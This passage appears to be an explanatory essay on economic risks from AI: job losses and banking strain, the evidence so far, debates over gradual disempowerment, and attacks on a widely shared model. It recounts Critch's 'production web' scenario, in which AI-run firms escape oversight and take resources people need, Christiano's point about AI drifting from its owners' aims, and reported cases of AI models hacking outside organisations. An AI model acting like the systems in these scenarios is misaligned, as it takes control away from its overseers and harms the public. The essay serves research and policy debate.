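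The mortgage step is less convincing on its own. Suppose office workers owe half of a bank's mortgage debt, 10% of these workers lose their jobs, half of those who do default, and the bank recovers 80% of each bad loan. The bank loses 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5% of its mortgages. For a serious loss, house prices would also have to fall. If 20% of the office workers lose their jobs and lower house prices cut the recovery to 60%, the bank loses 2% of its mortgages. That is a quarter of its capital if its capital equals 8% of its mortgages.

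### Would new demand replace the lost wages?

Many economists doubt that the spiral would get far, because money that firms save usually reaches somebody who spends it. If AI lets an accountancy firm cut its fee from €1,000 to €500, its client has €500 more to spend elsewhere. A restaurant or builder that gets the money may need more staff. The firm might prefer to keep its fee at €1,000, but if its rivals have the same AI, they will undercut it.

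Over long periods, this argument has held up well. David Autor and co-authors estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the creation of new tasks for people "reinstatement". Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that it may happen eventually, but they are concerned about the time before it does. An accountant may need years to train for another occupation, and by then AI may be able to do that one too.

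Lower prices also help people with debts less than people without them. Suppose the accountant's income falls by 30% and the prices of everything she buys fall by 20%. She can buy about an eighth less than before. But her mortgage payment stays the same, and if it took 30% of her old income, it takes 43% of her new one.

Citadel Securities, a large American trading firm, published a reply to Citrini within days. The firm argued that companies adopt new technology gradually and that growing use of AI would raise the price of computing power until people were again cheaper for some work. It also pointed out that employers were then advertising more jobs for software engineers, whose work AI was supposed to replace first.

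Central banks and governments could also respond. Central banks usually cut interest rates in a slump caused by weak spending, and they had some room to do so in late 2026 because many had been raising rates after an energy shock pushed up inflation. Governments could pay larger benefits. They entered 2026 with high debts, but in Citrini's scenario the economy still produces as much as before, so a government could in principle tax the owners of AI and give the money to people who would spend it. Whether it would do so in time depends on politics. Even if it did, people might still permanently lose economic influence, which is a separate danger from a slump.

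### What has happened to jobs so far?

The best-known evidence of harm concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University examined the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In an August 2026 update, they found that the gap for young workers was 19%, but they found no widespread displacement.

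Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then led them to cut back, which could explain part of the gap. The Stanford economists therefore compared young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs at the same firm, which rules out causes that affect the whole firm equally. Other causes remain possible, because a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring junior salespeople.

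Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours, and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on either by 2024. AI agents were not yet common then, and Denmark's labour laws differ from those of other countries. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab studied the whole American job market in 2025 and found that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread.

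These findings are more compatible than they seem. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers, a 19% gap amounts to about 0.4% of jobs, which is hard to see in national figures and far from the six-point rise in unemployment in Citrini's scenario. The young workers may be the first of many to be affected, or firms may have found that AI can do beginners' tasks and little else. The second explanation better fits the Census Bureau's finding that two-thirds of American firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks, at least for early 2026.

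### Could both crises happen?

If AI investment fails because the technology isn't good enough, firms won't use it to replace millions of people, so a forecaster can't consistently predict both that failure and Citrini's mass dismissals in the same industry in the same year. But investment losses and mass dismissals can happen together if AI works and becomes too cheap. Suppose an AI builder expected to charge €20,000 a year for AI that does an accountant's job, but competition from cheaper models cuts the price to €2,000. The accountant's employer then has even more reason to replace her, and the builder can't repay its lenders.

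One crisis could also lead to the other. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that American firms made most of their cuts to routine jobs during recessions, not steadily over time. An investment bust could therefore push firms to replace staff they would otherwise have kept, using AI run in data centres that new owners had bought cheaply. If job losses reduced consumer spending, firms would sell less and advertise less. Advertising brings in most of the revenue at Google and Meta, two of the largest builders of data centres, so they could have less to invest.

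The investment boom may also be hiding some of the damage to demand. Hyperscalers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on construction and equipment, which can make up for what displaced workers no longer buy. Job losses would therefore do the most harm if they came just after construction stopped. The ECB says that optimism about AI partly offset the energy shock of 2026. *El BCE avisa de riesgos para la estabilidad financiera* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Vujčić saw the fall in markets after the American midterm elections as a reason for caution.

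A private credit fund that has lent to both data centres and software companies could take losses on both at once if AI becomes both good and very cheap. The data centres couldn't charge enough to cover their debts, and the software companies would lose their customers. Lending to both offers some protection in other cases. If customers don't want AI, the data centres default but the software companies keep their subscribers. If AI is valuable and expensive, the data centres can pay even if some software companies can't.

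## Could commercial competition lead to a loss of human control?

Some AI researchers worry that commercial competition could gradually cause people to lose control of the economy or the state, perhaps permanently. Firms would hand one decision after another to AI because their rivals were doing the same. Nobody would have to intend this outcome, and living standards could rise for much of the time. A lasting loss of control would still count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

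The argument has four premises:

- AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, including management.
- Firms that keep people in their decisions lose to firms that don't.
- Companies and governments serve people largely because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
- People who have lost influence find it hard to regain.

The lender from the earlier examples already lets its model approve small loans. Suppose it next lets AI approve every loan, then choose which kinds of business to lend to, and finally run the company under a board that reads a monthly summary. Each step raises profits, so other lenders do the same. The plumber may still get his loan, perhaps on better terms. But if he objects to how lenders treat people like him, he won't find a loan officer, manager or director who understands their decisions well enough to change them.

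### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which such a process ends in human extinction. Software companies start selling an AI assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it heavily pull ahead, so the rest follow. The mostly automated firms trade with one another because they close deals faster than firms run by people. Some build robots and factories, and one develops software that can do engineers' work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, these firms have replaced nearly all their staff, who leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls this self-sufficient network of firms the production web.

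At first people enjoy very cheap goods. But the firms switch to digital currencies that regulators can't trace, and even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. Competition law is little help, because it focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the firms are harming them, they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut down the well-defended factories. The firms then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

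Critch tells several versions of the story, and all of them end the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who is in front, even if one person wanders off for a while. If he is right, fixing or closing a single company would achieve little, because another would take over its role. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

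All the versions assume that a firm that automates less than its competitors will quickly lose out to them, so changing which job disappears first doesn't test that assumption. A reader of the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against firms that automate too much.

### At which decision would a firm stop serving its owners?

In the comments beneath the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how the story could happen if each firm's AI did what its shareholders wanted. He argued that such a firm would also automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible, but would then spend the proceeds on its shareholders, who need food and air. If food became scarce, its AI should work as hard to secure food as to build factories. He asked at which decision the firm would stop serving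 its owners, and why its AI wouldn't warn the board beforehand.

Critch answered that the board would already have given up the meetings at which it could hear the warning. In his scenario, the AI manager at first checks regularly that its decisions are what the board wants. These meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI may point out that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this because rival boards have done the same. Every board would prefer that they all kept the meetings, but they fail to agree to do so, and competition law may prevent such an agreement. Firms neglect shared precautions for much the same reason.

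Christiano was not persuaded that competition was the main problem. In his view, an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment, so better alignment would prevent the disaster. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a tiny gap can grow. If each step preserves 99.99% of what the board wanted and the losses multiply, about half is left after 7,000 steps and practically nothing after a million. That calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, which is why the meetings matter.

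Another commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how much work a check would take. If a small team could check an AI manager in a couple of days, a firm that skipped the check would have an AI that was only slightly misaligned, and a competitive reason to leave it that way. If the check took nearly as much effort as training the AI, the firm would never have had a well-aligned AI.

Carl Shulman, who also took part, doubted that governments would do nothing. They already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. Only a few governments would have to agree, and they could give up some growth and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He thought it possible but unlikely that America and China would knowingly take enormous risks anyway.

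### What does it cost to keep people in charge?

Christiano also argued that looking after people would cost so little that ruthless firms would gain on the others very slowly. Suppose two firms start with equal wealth and each earns 10% a year. One reinvests everything. The other reinvests a fraction s of its earnings and spends the rest on people, for instance on dividends or on human checks that slow its growth. After t years, the second firm's share of their joint wealth is

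(1 + 0.1s)ᵗ / [(1 + 0.1s)ᵗ + 1.1ᵗ]

| Second firm reinvests | Its share after 50 years | Years until its share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44% | about 480 |
| 80% | 29% | about 120 |
| 50% | 9% | about 47 |

If a firm spends a twentieth of its earnings on people, competitors that spend nothing on people take centuries to displace it, and a government could cancel their advantage with a small tax on them. If the firm spends half its earnings on people, they displace it in less than a working lifetime.

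The second firm's owners can grow richer even as their share of the two firms' combined wealth shrinks. If the firm starts with 100 and reinvests half its earnings, it pays them 5 in the first year and about 57 a year half a century later. They can live comfortably on that if factories can make more of whatever they want to buy. But if the two firms' owners are bidding for a fixed supply of land, and each group gets a share in proportion to its wealth, the second firm's owners end up with 9% of the land instead of half.

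Critch thought that small advantages would add up without ever alarming governments enough to act, and that anyone who wanted influence would copy or invest in the most ruthless firms. Christiano asked why those firms would grow faster than patient investors who care about people and save money to help them later. The example supports Christiano in one respect, since a firm's growth depends on how much it reinvests and not on its reasons for doing so. Critch suggested that organisations with simple aims, such as maximum production, would find it easier to cooperate. But Christiano pointed out that a firm that gave its know-how to a foreign rival to increase production would lose money, and competition would work against it.

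### When could firms without people win?

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses economic theory to model firms that can employ people, AI or both, which helps somewhat in estimating the size of the cost. It presents its results as scenarios, not forecasts. Imas, Koh and Legg work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names.

In one example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average coding score a and average writing score b, or 2/(1/a + 1/b), which stays low if either score is low. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, which gives it a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would be more than twice as competent as any of these people but still less competent than the team. Tests that compare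 AI with one person at a time can therefore make AI seem closer to outcompeting human firms than it is.

The model separates workers' competence from their coordination, which is how well they build on one another's work. More competence raises output at every size of firm. Better coordination lets firms grow by limiting the meetings and misunderstandings that come with adding people. If c is the coordination score, output per worker is highest in a firm with 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers. That is 6 workers at a score of 0.75, about 16 at 0.9, and 174 at 0.99. At a score of 1 or more, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

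AI could therefore improve steadily for years without removing people from firms, then cross this threshold and allow a huge AI firm to suddenly displace human firms. Imas and colleagues find that human employment changes gradually when AI replaces workers inside mixed firms, but can change suddenly when all-AI firms outcompete human firms. They call their formula somewhat ad hoc, so the particular numbers mean little. AI also seems well short of the threshold, since in tests they cite, teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. But if the model is broadly right, a long period in which people keep their jobs in firms would be weak evidence that they will continue to keep them.

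### Gradual disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state

Critch's story is mostly about companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the same thing could happen in culture and government, and that people would find it harder to resist because each change would reinforce the others. They call this step-by-step loss of influence, as AI replaces people, gradual disempowerment. They argue that institutions have served people fairly well so far because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions can't run without human work and thought. AI could remove this dependence on people and so weaken their ability to steer institutions.

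About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and they have money mostly because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work, firms have less reason to produce what former workers want. Expecting AI to replace workers can speed up the replacement. A student who thinks AI will do accounting in ten years has little reason to study accounting, and a firm has little reason to train her. Human accountants then become scarcer, which makes AI more necessary.

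Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The owners who grew richer but lost most of their land show how the first can lead to the second. If AI firms can pay more for land and energy than people can, people may become unable to afford food and heating even while the economy produces more than ever.

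Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. The paper's small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of instructions. This did little harm. AI companions, which offer patience and affection that people often can't find elsewhere, could have more influence over what their users believe.

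Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI to watch the population and control protests could become similarly independent of its people. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted laws too complex for voters or politicians to follow.

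A healthy institution may keep others in check, as when a government regulates companies, but those others can also influence it. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same to oppose limits on AI. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If a government replaces lost wages with payments to every citizen, it protects their incomes but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

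Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of this is. They describe incentives that push toward a loss of human control, but they don't show that these outweigh the incentives against it.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that gradual disempowerment through competition is only convincing if AI is also misaligned or a small group of people gains the power that everyone else loses. If AI replaces all workers, wages disappear, but the income goes to the people who own the AI. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and the richest tenth of the population owns 80% of all capital. Once AI does all the work, that tenth receives 80% of all income. This would be terrible for most people, but humans as a group would own as much as before.

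Davidson also finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose control. There are perhaps a few dozen of them, they would badly want to keep their power, and well-aligned AI would warn them if they were about to lose it. He guesses that a future in which alignment works and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Because the loss of control would be gradual, people could study it and respond as it happened, with help from AI.

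Kulveit replied that legally owning something may not give a person control over it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king has little say in how the government spends it. Property rights depend on the state enforcing them, so people with no wages would rely on the state's goodwill more than they do now. A co-author added that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

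Another commenter objected that the British monarchy's loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and the French Revolution gave later kings further reason to give up power. The example still supports Kulveit's narrower point that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

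They also disagreed about whom AI would obey. Kulveit expects governments and large companies to use AI that serves the institution, whose nominal head often serves it more than controls it. Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't notice and change the AI's instructions. A co-author answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Once some leaders did so, others would have to follow to avoid falling behind.

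The same co-author's main worry was that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI. Competition could then push firms to use misaligned systems even if researchers knew how to build aligned ones. This narrows the disagreement considerably, since Davidson accepts that competition could lead people to hand decisions to misaligned AI. He would call that a misalignment problem, while Kulveit's co-author would also blame competition. The difference matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because new alignment methods won't help if competition keeps firms from using them.

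Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, AI doesn't seek power but is never fully aligned. To keep up with others, people have to use AI systems that give their owners a tiny part of what they produce and spend the rest on worthless aims. People adopt ideologies that excuse this, and companies sell AI that flatters those beliefs because customers dislike AI that tells them the truth. Davidson still doubted that this would last, since people could put millions of AI researchers to work on better alignment.

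If Davidson is right about concentrated power, a few owners and officials would keep control, so commercial competition would not cause a loss of human control in the strict sense. The difference would be small for an ordinary person such as a plumber, who would have little control in either case.

### Were people ever in control?

In the Marginal Revolution post *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen calls the paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen but questions whether humans were ever in control. He argues that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, with or without AI, and that people are mostly safe because the rest of society hardly ever unites against them. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to unite against people either, least of all American and Chinese systems together. Since developers can copy advanced models cheaply, he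 expects many people to own AI and many centres of power to check one another.

Cowen's argument works well against scenarios in which AI systems conspire, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require a conspiracy. In Critch's story, competition leads boards to give up oversight, so more centres of power could make things worse. Cowen is more persuasive on ownership. The more widely people own AI, the more of its income reaches them, and the less they have to rely on wages or government generosity.

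He is also right that nobody steers the whole economy. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that people share influence over it, as customers who can go elsewhere or workers who can strike, and that they could lose that influence.

### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Small harms could also add up in a different way, according to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Her accumulative hypothesis of existential risk, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, is that many AI-related harms slowly weaken society until some event causes a collapse it can't recover from. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario: manipulation, threats to security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Several of these involve misuse as well as ordinary business.

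Suppose a country can absorb a shock of size 10, and five separate harms each reduce that limit by 1. A shock of size 7, which the country would once have survived, would now overwhelm it. The harms could include bank failures or a wave of job losses, even if the economy seemed to recover each time. None of the five would have looked like an existential threat on its own. The hypothesis requires damage to build up faster than society repairs it, but it doesn't require AI to be better than people at most work.

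Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing scenarios in which each harm makes the next one worse and people do little to repair the damage. He finds it implausible that societies would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. People form movements, governments change course, and countries adopt technology at different speeds, so a trend that looks steady can split or reverse.

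Opposition to AI doesn't necessarily make society safer. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, before anyone has built it. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, society could be disrupted if people who expect AI to take away their influence act early, perhaps violently. His paper shows that human influence might not decline smoothly, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He uses historical comparisons to suggest mechanisms, not to measure their strength.

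### Which premises have evidence today?

The premise that AI is getting better and cheaper has the most evidence. Imas and colleagues write that AI is beginning to match or exceed people in many fields, but that employment and market structure have so far changed little, apart from signs such as leaner start-ups and fewer layers of management. The claim that AI will become better than people at most work, including running whole companies, is still a forecast.

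In a few markets, firms that keep people in every decision lose to their competitors. High-frequency trading firms, for example, have to leave each trade to software. But people still decide how much the software may risk, and an exchange can halt trading, as one did in the flash crash of 2010. Elsewhere, firms sometimes gain by bringing people back. The Swedish payments company Klarna began hiring people for customer service again in 2025, after its chief executive said its reliance on AI had lowered quality. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone.

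The historical evidence is mixed on whether institutions serve people because they depend on them. Many oil-rich states fit the claim, since their governments rely less on their citizens' work and serve them poorly. Norway is an exception, though it was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so their treatment is a poor guide to how people would be treated in a society that needs hardly anybody's work.

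There is even less evidence about whether lost influence would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Dependence alone doesn't meet that test. A government that relies on AI to collect taxes still has control if it can change the system's aims or replace it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, assumes that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to keep the vote, but fear that voting may no longer have much effect.

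Researchers can't yet measure which of them is closer to the truth. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment needs a formal framework that defines it clearly, even for military AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the money it spends without supervision, and the complexity of laws. *Who's in Charge?* looks instead for signs that AI has distorted a user's beliefs or led her to judgements that aren't really her own. That is a different kind of harm, because a person can think clearly and still have no influence over her bank or government.

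Numerical estimates of the danger are personal judgements. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival societies would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out this century. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result.

People have regained influence from powerful companies and governments before. Workers won the vote and shorter hours partly by threatening to strike, at a time when employers couldn't run their factories without them. That threat would give workers little leverage if AI could do their work, but no society has yet had to manage without this kind of leverage.

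## How does this risk compare with misuse and with coordination failures among AI systems?

In most accounts of gradual disempowerment, nobody attacks anyone, and each firm's AI may work much as its buyer expected. Such a case has no obvious place when AI risks are divided into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people who use this division focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned, and overlook technologies that work as intended and still make a disaster more likely.

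### How researchers sort the causes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. Train schedules depended so closely on one another that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which put pressure even on governments that only wanted to defend themselves. Historians still debate how much this contributed to the war, but nobody misused the railways and the trains ran properly.

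They call such causes structural. A risk is structural if it would stay about the same after any one person or firm changed its behaviour. They compare a structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Most of the risk from ordinary commercial use fits this description. If one of the ten firms in the earlier example drops the shared model, the other nine still fail together.

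Commercial pressure can also contribute to what looks like a plain accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned emergency braking off. They feared that braking too often would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project.

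*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms by who made the AI and what the makers expected, so the same flawed credit model could fall into any of four classes, depending on its history.

| History of the credit model | Critch and Russell's class |
|---|---|
| Many firms built parts of it, and nobody was responsible for the whole | Diffusion of responsibility |
| A vendor built it for one small lender and did not expect forty to use it | Bigger than expected |
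| The vendor expected wide use but thought the model was sound | Worse than expected |
| The vendor knew the data included no recession and sold it anyway | Wilful indifference |

Critch and Russell have two further classes for AI that criminals or states build to do harm. They place the 2010 flash crash and Critch's production web under diffusion of responsibility. These classes help a court or regulator decide whom to hold responsible, but the plumber can't get a loan in any of the four cases.

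Critch and Russell consider the makers' intent when they classify risks, so some misuse ends up in an unexpected class. In one of their fictional stories, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to test its moderation software. The collection leaks, and people who want to stir up hatred start using it. The story still belongs to the "bigger than expected" class because the company intended no harm.

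The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large international group of experts wrote for governments, sorts risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The risks from ordinary commercial use fall under the last two. An unreliable lending model is a malfunction, while job losses and people's growing reliance on AI are systemic risks. The report has no separate section on financial crises or on dependence on a few suppliers, although the 2025 edition had one on market concentration and single points of failure.

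Researchers agree much more about the causes of misuse than about the causes of harmful interactions between AI systems. *The AI risk repository* (2024) is a database of risks from earlier publications, sorted by whether people or AI cause them and whether the cause is intentional. For disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, 68% of the entries describe deliberate acts by people. For risks from several AI systems acting together, no combination of cause and intent accounts for more than 32%.

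### Removing one cause at a time

Real events have several causes, so it is often more useful to ask whether the harm would still have happened without one of them than to assign the event to a category. For example, we can ask whether it would have happened if nobody had intended it, if the firms had not been under pressure to compete, or if their AI systems had never reacted to one another.

| Event | Nobody means harm | No pressure to compete | AI systems never react to one another |
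|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update to a model that forty lenders use | Same harm | Probably less harm | Same harm |
| An AI-assisted attack on a supplier that forty lenders share | No attack | Probably less harm | About the same harm |
| A chain of automated bond sales | Same harm | Probably less harm | Much less harm |

The faulty update could stop lending without an attacker or any contact between the lenders' systems. Competition contributed to the risk by leading lenders to buy the cheapest accurate model and dismiss the loan officers who could have taken over when it failed. Without that pressure, some lenders might have kept those officers. But if the lenders had ended competition by merging into one, a single fault could still have stopped all lending.

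Removing the attacker would prevent this attack on the supplier, but the weakness he exploited would remain, and another attacker could find it or an accident could expose it. As with the faulty update, the damage is large because the lenders depend on the same supplier.

Most of the damage from the chain of sales comes from funds reacting to each other's sales. In the earlier example where all the funds held the same bonds, bad news lowered the price by 2%, the first round of forced sales lowered it by another 3%, and later rounds brought the total fall to 13.3%. If every fund had sold once in response to the news and then stopped, the price would have fallen by only about 5%. Replacing the AI with human traders wouldn't have prevented the later rounds, because the funds' debts forced them to sell, but it would have slowed the chain and given the funds' lenders time to relax their limits.

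### The risks side by side

The last column leaves out collusion, because the firms whose systems take part gain from it.

| | Ordinary commercial use | Misuse | Coordination failure among AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | No | Yes | No |
| Speed | Builds up over years, can strike within minutes | Hours to months, at a time the attacker picks | Seconds to weeks |
| Likely scale | One industry; in some scenarios, all of society | Usually one victim; at worst, mass death | Usually one market |
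| Visibility | Low until something fails | Damage often obvious, culprit hidden | Result obvious, cause hard to trace |
| Reversibility | High for outages, low for lost skills and influence | Low for destroyed data and deaths | High for prices, low for bankruptcies |
| Who can stop it | Suppliers for a single fault; regulators or many firms together for the dependence | Suppliers, AI developers and police | Whoever runs the market |
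| Evidence | Outages observed, crises only modelled | Cyber-attacks observed, mass killing with AI not | Observed with older software, with AI mostly in experiments |

Ordinary commercial use differs from misuse most clearly in intent, though a vendor that knowingly sells a flawed model comes close to misuse. Intent also distinguishes break-ins that look alike from outside. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* mentions incidents in 2026 in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly hacked outside organisations. These count as accidents if the developers did not intend them.

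Commercial dependence grows slowly as a firm rewrites its procedures and lets staff go. An outage can then stop work within minutes, while a mispriced loan book may take years to fail. Attackers may prepare for months or exploit a new weakness within hours. Trading systems can set one another off in seconds, but the two factories' padded orders would take weeks to mislead their supplier.

Scale is harder to compare because each risk's usual case differs so much from its worst case. The usual commercial failure is an outage, and the worst is a lasting loss of human control, though that outcome depends on several uncertain premises. Most misuse has a single victim, such as a firm whose files criminals lock until it pays, but misuse could also lead more directly to mass death. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement in which an international group of experts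 warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology. A coordination failure usually affects only the market where the systems interact, but it can spread if the firms that lose money owe a lot to others.

An error shared by many lenders is hard to detect because their agreement looks like confirmation. Some misuse is obvious, because criminals who want a ransom announce themselves, but spies may stay hidden for years. When trading systems trigger one another's sales, everyone sees the price fall, but investigators need records from many firms to explain it. American regulators took nearly five months to publish their report on the 2010 flash crash. In 2015 prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, although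 economists dispute how much his orders mattered that day. An event that looked like a coordination failure may therefore have included some misuse.

Deliberate damage can be harder to reverse than accidental damage, as two software updates show. In 2024 a faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed millions of machines. The company wanted to end the damage as soon as possible, and people could fix the machines by deleting the file and restarting. In June 2017 attackers who wanted to cause lasting damage hid a program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and scrambled their files so that they had no practical way to recover them. A White House estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion.

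Other harms are also hard to undo, even when no attacker is involved. A lender can't quickly rebuild a department of loan officers, and people who lose political influence may not regain it. Prices recover more easily, and after the flash crash exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. But a fund that goes bankrupt during a fall stays bankrupt when prices recover.

A supplier can withdraw a faulty update, but no single customer can end an industry's dependence on that supplier. Nagaraj and Lee add that bringing the customers together may not be enough. In their model of prevention, each firm spends too little whatever the others do, because part of the benefit goes to them. If all the firms promised to spend more, each would still gain by breaking the promise. For misuse, a supplier can improve its defences, an AI developer can close the attacker's account, and police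 can arrest the attacker. The developer can do little if the attacker runs a downloaded model on his own computers. An exchange can halt a chain of automated sales, as one did for five seconds in 2010, but when firms' agents bargain directly with one another, there may be nobody who can halt them.

The evidence is strongest for misuse in cyber-attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. There is no comparable case of AI-assisted mass killing. Firms making ordinary commercial use of AI have had outages, but banking crises and loss of control from such use have appeared only in models and scenarios. Older software has caused coordination failures, including the one behind Amazon's cloud outage, but the evidence of such failures among AI agents comes mostly from simulated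 markets. Darius and colleagues say research into systemic risks from interacting AI is in its early stages.

### Why an attacker may choose a widely used model

An attack can do more damage than an accident involving the same dependence. A bad update affects whichever shared model has the fault, on a random day. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker chooses both the target and the moment. If trading agents share a model, the attacker can wait until markets are already under stress, when positions are most exposed and people have the least time to check what the agents are doing.

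Suppose markets are under stress on 20 of 250 trading days, and a failure of the shared model does 10 units of damage on those days and 1 unit on the others. A failure on a random day does 1.72 units of damage on average. An attacker who waits for a day of market stress to cause the failure does 10 units, nearly six times as much.

The attacker's choice of target depends on costs as well as gains. Nagaraj and Lee assume that he gains M for each firm that uses the shared model, or v from attacking one separate firm. If the attack on the shared model costs him C, including the expected punishment, and the attack on the single firm costs him c, the shared model is the better target when the number of firms using it is more than

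(C − c + v)/M

Suppose an attacker gains 1 for each firm that uses the shared model. Getting past the supplier's defences costs 20, and the expected punishment is 10, so C is 30. Attacking a single firm would bring in 5 and cost 1. He prefers to attack the shared model if more than 34 firms use it. If the supplier doubles the cost of getting past its defences, the threshold rises to 54. For a hostile state that doesn't fear punishment, it falls from 34 to 24.

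In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, an attacker who wants money switches to attacking the shared model once it has about 36 users, and one who mainly wants to do damage switches at about 5. A firm that adopts a popular model can therefore create another externality by making every existing customer a more likely victim.

The danger can keep growing beyond the threshold. In Nagaraj and Lee's earlier accident example, harm averaged 0.75 in the worst 5% of cases when the number of agents was very large. In the version with an attacker, the attacker tries harder as the prize grows, so the chance of a successful attack rises in proportion to the number of agents.

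| Agents sharing the model | Chance of a successful attack | Average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.16 |
| 60 | 3% | 0.75 |
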